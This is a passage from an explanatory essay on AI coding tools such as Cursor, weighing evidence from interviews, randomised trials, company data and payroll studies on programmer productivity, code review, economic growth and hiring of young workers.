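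That is a sensible way to choose a button, but it is much riskier for logic the video doesn't show. A recording of the online shop might show a correct receipt for a domestic customer while refunds abroad still used the wrong currency.

Cursor's experiment with a web browser shows how large the problem can get. Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that a swarm of Cursor's agents worked on a browser for a week in January 2026 with no human help, and that Truell wrote that it "kind of works". Some agents planned the work, others carried it out, and a judge decided after each cycle whether the project was finished. Willison noted that they had written more than a million lines. One person reading 500 lines an hour would need 2,000 hours, about a working year, to read a million. Willison had earlier called the existing tests for browsers a "cheat code"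 for such a project, since they let agents check much of the behaviour without anyone reading the code. Most companies have no comparable tests for their own software.

Truell's aim seems to have become more modest as agents have taken on more work. Truell and Asif offer a higher level of abstraction "with the ability to dig deeper when you want". That lets programmers inspect any part of a program, which is useful but much less than understanding all of it. They also list "micromanaging" agents among the problems still to solve, and promise to keep investing in the traditional code editor "until codebases are self-driving".

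## Programmers' jobs, hiring and productivity

At Stripe Sessions, Bu asked Truell what skills he looked for in new developers. According to Stripe's transcript, Truell first said that AI made hiring "way more attractive", because Cursor had many things it wanted to build and each new engineer could now build more of them. He also thought that people who had spent years working on huge old codebases with hundreds of colleagues had stopped noticing how slowly the work moved.

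His argument assumes that the company has enough useful work left to do. If it does, an engineer who gets twice as much done is worth more to it. If it has only a fixed list of tasks, it can finish the list with half the people. Across a whole market, the outcome depends on how much more software customers buy as it gets cheaper. In a simple model where wages are the only cost and customers get the full saving, multiplying productivity by A multiplies the number of programmers employed by

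A^(ε − 1)

where ε, the elasticity of demand, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If productivity doubles and ε is 1.5, employment rises by 41%. If ε is 0.5, it falls by 29%. Truell gave no estimate of demand outside his own company.

The growth of Cursor's staff since 2025 fits Truell's argument but is weak evidence for it. The company's revenue was growing so fast that it would probably have needed many more engineers even if AI had made none of them faster.

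On the podcast, Truell asked Collison who would be the most unexpected beneficiary if Cursor automated much of today's programming. He suggested designers, and graduate students who have good ideas but are less skilled at making things on computers. Collison listed some stock answers, including San Francisco property and copper, and said he had asked many people without hearing a convincing answer.

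### Who Cursor wanted to hire

Truell told Bu that Cursor's hiring process was much like the best ones of the previous five years. Cursor valued the ability to learn above experience with a particular "stack", the set of languages and tools a team uses. He thought this ability mattered even more now that the tools were changing so fast.

Cursor also banned AI from its hour-long engineering interviews, and Truell gave two reasons. First, solving a small technical problem without AI was still a good indicator of how well someone thought and learned. Second, Cursor kept meeting excellent programmers who didn't use AI yet, and allowing it in a one-hour test would be unfair to them. He preferred to hire these people and teach them, and he valued their first impressions of Cursor because they noticed what was confusing or too complicated.

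The second reason has since weakened. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which more than 70% of developers said they used AI every day. The first reason doesn't depend on how many people use the tools, but it assumes that people who program well without AI will also be good at directing agents and checking their work. That seems likely, though Truell offered only his own experience of seeing such recruits do well.

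### Collison and the missing growth

Collison told Truell that Stripe's employees reported that Cursor had made them very significantly more productive. The accuracy of those reports mattered to him because Stripe spent more on creating software than on anything else. But when Truell asked whether AI was visible in productivity statistics, Collison was doubtful. According to The a16z Show's transcript, he said that American growth had been somewhat better than expected for two years. If AI were the cause, he would have expected a similar improvement elsewhere, because anyone can use these models, but growth outside the United States had not been encouraging.

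This is a reasonable but rough first check. Countries with the same access to AI may use it at very different rates, and many other things affect growth. Collison stressed that new technology takes a long time to spread through an economy. Truell asked whether economists would need new measures to see the benefit. Collison didn't think so, because any massive improvement in the economy would show up in GDP, the total value of what a country produces.

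To support his caution, he recalled Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, telling the economist Tyler Cowen that AI would add half a percentage point a year to growth. He thought it significant that an optimist would choose such a low figure. But the figure was Cowen's, and in the transcript of Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)* (2025), Clark puts American growth in ten years at 3% in his bear case and 5% in his bull case. Cowen gives the recent average as 2.2%.

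An extra half a percentage point of growth a year for ten years would leave the economy about 5% bigger than it would otherwise have been, while ten years at Clark's rates would leave it between 8% and 31% bigger. But Clark agreed with Collison about slow diffusion. He kept his numbers below those of many colleagues because large sectors such as healthcare change slowly.

Collison also mentioned a new paper that he had added to his reading list that day, though he had read only the abstract. It apparently used a natural experiment to compare people by how heavily they used language models, and found no gain in productivity. He declined to vouch for its methods. He gave no title or author, and his description is too general to identify the paper. The timing narrows the search only a little, because Marginal Revolution's *My excellent Conversation with Jack Clark* (2025) announced the Clark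 interview in May and Cursor released the podcast in mid-July.

By February 2026 Collison sounded much more excited. He told the technology talk show TBPN (2026) that there was "at least a reasonable chance" people would look back on that quarter as the first of the singularity, when technological progress begins to run away. He was talking about where things might be heading, and may still have thought that the economic statistics showed little.

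### Timing programmers with and without AI

The best-known evidence against relying on programmers' own reports comes from the same months as the two conversations. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's models.

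Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. At those rates, a task that takes two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, but the developers would believe it had taken 1 hour 36 minutes.

Random assignment makes this good evidence about cause, but only for a narrow group. The programmers knew their code extremely well, their projects had high standards, and only 44% had used Cursor before. The size of the effect was also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% slower. The trial shows that experienced programmers can sincerely misjudge whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down, though it doesn't show that Stripe's employees were wrong about Cursor.

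METR's first trial is also out of date as a measure of the tools. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, but the larger problem was that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

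To see how much this could matter, suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 10%, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52%. If the developer keeps the long task out of the experiment, the measured saving is only 10%. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason, and that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. METR also lowered participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may also have changed who took part. Participants who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

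### A company that tried to double its output

He and colleagues followed the kind of company where AI should do well. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. Its developers used Cursor at first, but Claude Code soon became more widely used, and the company had dropped Cursor by February 2026.

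The researchers had data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, and based their estimates on the 564 developers with at least three active months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To separate AI's contribution from everything else that had changed, they compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and then compared that change with what happened to colleagues in the same months. In slightly simplified form, their preferred model is

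log(y) = α + γ + βA + λ log(1 + C)

Here y is the number of pull requests one developer made in one month, α is that developer's usual level, and γ captures anything that affected everyone that month. A is 1 if the developer used AI that month and 0 otherwise, and C is the number of AI-written lines the developer had accumulated by the month before. Starting to use AI added 0.11 to the logarithm, which means about 12% more pull requests. By April 2026, accumulated use had added roughly another 0.27. The total of 0.38 means 1.46 times as many pull requests.

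The true effect could be larger, because γ also includes any benefit of AI that reached all developers at once, such as automated review. It could also be smaller, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and productive people may use them more. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at about 14% and 18%, but neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. The evidence that AI raised output at this company is fairly strong, but the exact amount is uncertain.

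In code repositories created since 2022, adoption raised output by 44%. In older ones the estimate was 12%, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference, but a company like Stripe, whose main difficulty is changing a large old system, should expect less than the average gain.

Code review also changed. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Truell had told Bu that the less enjoyable parts of programming would go away, but many programmers would not see it as an improvement to write less code by hand and have more of other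 people's code to approve, as happened at this company.

Developers didn't reverse merged changes more often, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, though slower damage is harder to detect. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found a lasting trade-off between speed and quality in open-source projects that adopted Cursor.

Human review is also limited elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the median gap in review rates between these and pull requests with traces of AI was 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. But among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024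 to below 30%.

### From written code to economic growth

Pull requests are an early stage of making software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the gains through the later stages, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

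With all three kinds of tool, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code and 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases, the numbered versions that users can install. This wasn't a randomised experiment, so some of the increase may reflect developers adopting AI tools just as a busy period begins. The researchers tested for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. Any remaining bias doesn't easily explain why the gain shrinks so much between lines of code and releases.

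Their explanation is that code and human effort are poor substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all. For a single stage in which code X and human work H count equally, that gives

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code, X, rises from 1 to 2.8 while human capacity for the rest of the work, H, stays at 1, output Y rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%. If X rises to 2.8 and H doubles, output rises by 127%. The equal weights are invented and the full model has several stages, but the example shows why a company could gain more from faster reviewing and testing than from even more code.

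More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software either. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new applications across four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but no rise in total use during the first three months after launch. A growing share had almost no users. The new programs may be poor, or users may need longer to discover them. Either way, the finding fits Collison's worry about getting more software but not better software. However, the study mostly excludes software that businesses write for themselves and for other businesses, which includes most of what Stripe makes.

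All these measures can give different results for the currency change in the online shop. An agent makes the 12 edits in a few minutes, and the programmer feels much faster. If the agent splits the work into three pull requests, that count triples. The shop still publishes one release, perhaps after waiting a week for someone to check the refunds. The economy gains only if the change produces something of value, such as more sales abroad or less time spent answering confused customers.

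GDP may leave out part of even that gain. National accounts generally value software a company writes for its own use at what it cost to make, so a programmer who produces twice as much for the same salary doesn't directly add to GDP. Programming is also a fairly small part of the economy. If it made up 2% of GDP and its useful output rose by 30% over three years, growth would be about 0.2 percentage points a year higher, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. So Collison could have been right about the statistics without Stripe's employees being wrong about Cursor.

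Collison later heard a different objection from one of his guests, the investor Daniel Gross, in Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*. Gross compares advanced AI to China's entry into world trade, which brought in a producer with much lower costs and pushed prices down. If AI does the same, spending may grow slowly while people get much more for their money. Statisticians correct GDP for price changes, but they can easily miss improvements in quality or products that become free. Collison still seems right that a massive gain would appear in GDP, but it is much less safe to conclude from flat GDP figures that programmers have gained nothing.

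### Jobs for young workers

None of these studies shows whether companies respond to higher productivity by hiring more people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined employment using American payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, while employment in less exposed ones had grown by about 10%. Employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

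Most of the difference came from companies hiring fewer young people, with little sign that more of them were leaving or losing their jobs. The decline was concentrated in jobs where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in jobs where they mainly use it to help with their own work. This suggests a limit to Truell's argument. A company may find experienced programmers more attractive now that they have agents, and so stop hiring juniors for the simpler tasks.

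Junior programmers will not necessarily lose out. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three field experiments in which companies gave an autocomplete tool to randomly chosen developers. Across 4,867 developers, the tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, and less experienced developers gained more. He and colleagues found broadly similar gains at every level of engineer. But if a senior programmer can give a task to an agent for a few dollars, it may not matter that AI also makes juniors faster.

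Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the gap appeared before generative AI was widely used, it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Interest rates and remote work don't seem to explain it. The pattern remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, which makes the finding more convincing for young workers in general but less informative about programmers. Their main sample includes only firms present throughout from January 2021, so it misses newer companies. They got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but the payroll company's clients may still not represent start-ups well, and Truell's argument is most plausible for start-ups.

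Other researchers have since found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. This makes the pattern less likely to be peculiar to one set of payroll records. But those effects began in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only that November, so AI may not have started the decline, even if it later made the decline worse.

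At the company that tried to double its output, total pull requests grew 3.1 times and pull requests per active developer grew 2.09 times, which implies that about 48% more people were contributing code in April 2026 than in early 2025. Some of the additional contributors were probably managers who had gone back to programming, and He and colleagues did not estimate AI's effect on hiring. But at least in this case, a large rise in output per developer did not reduce the number of people writing software.
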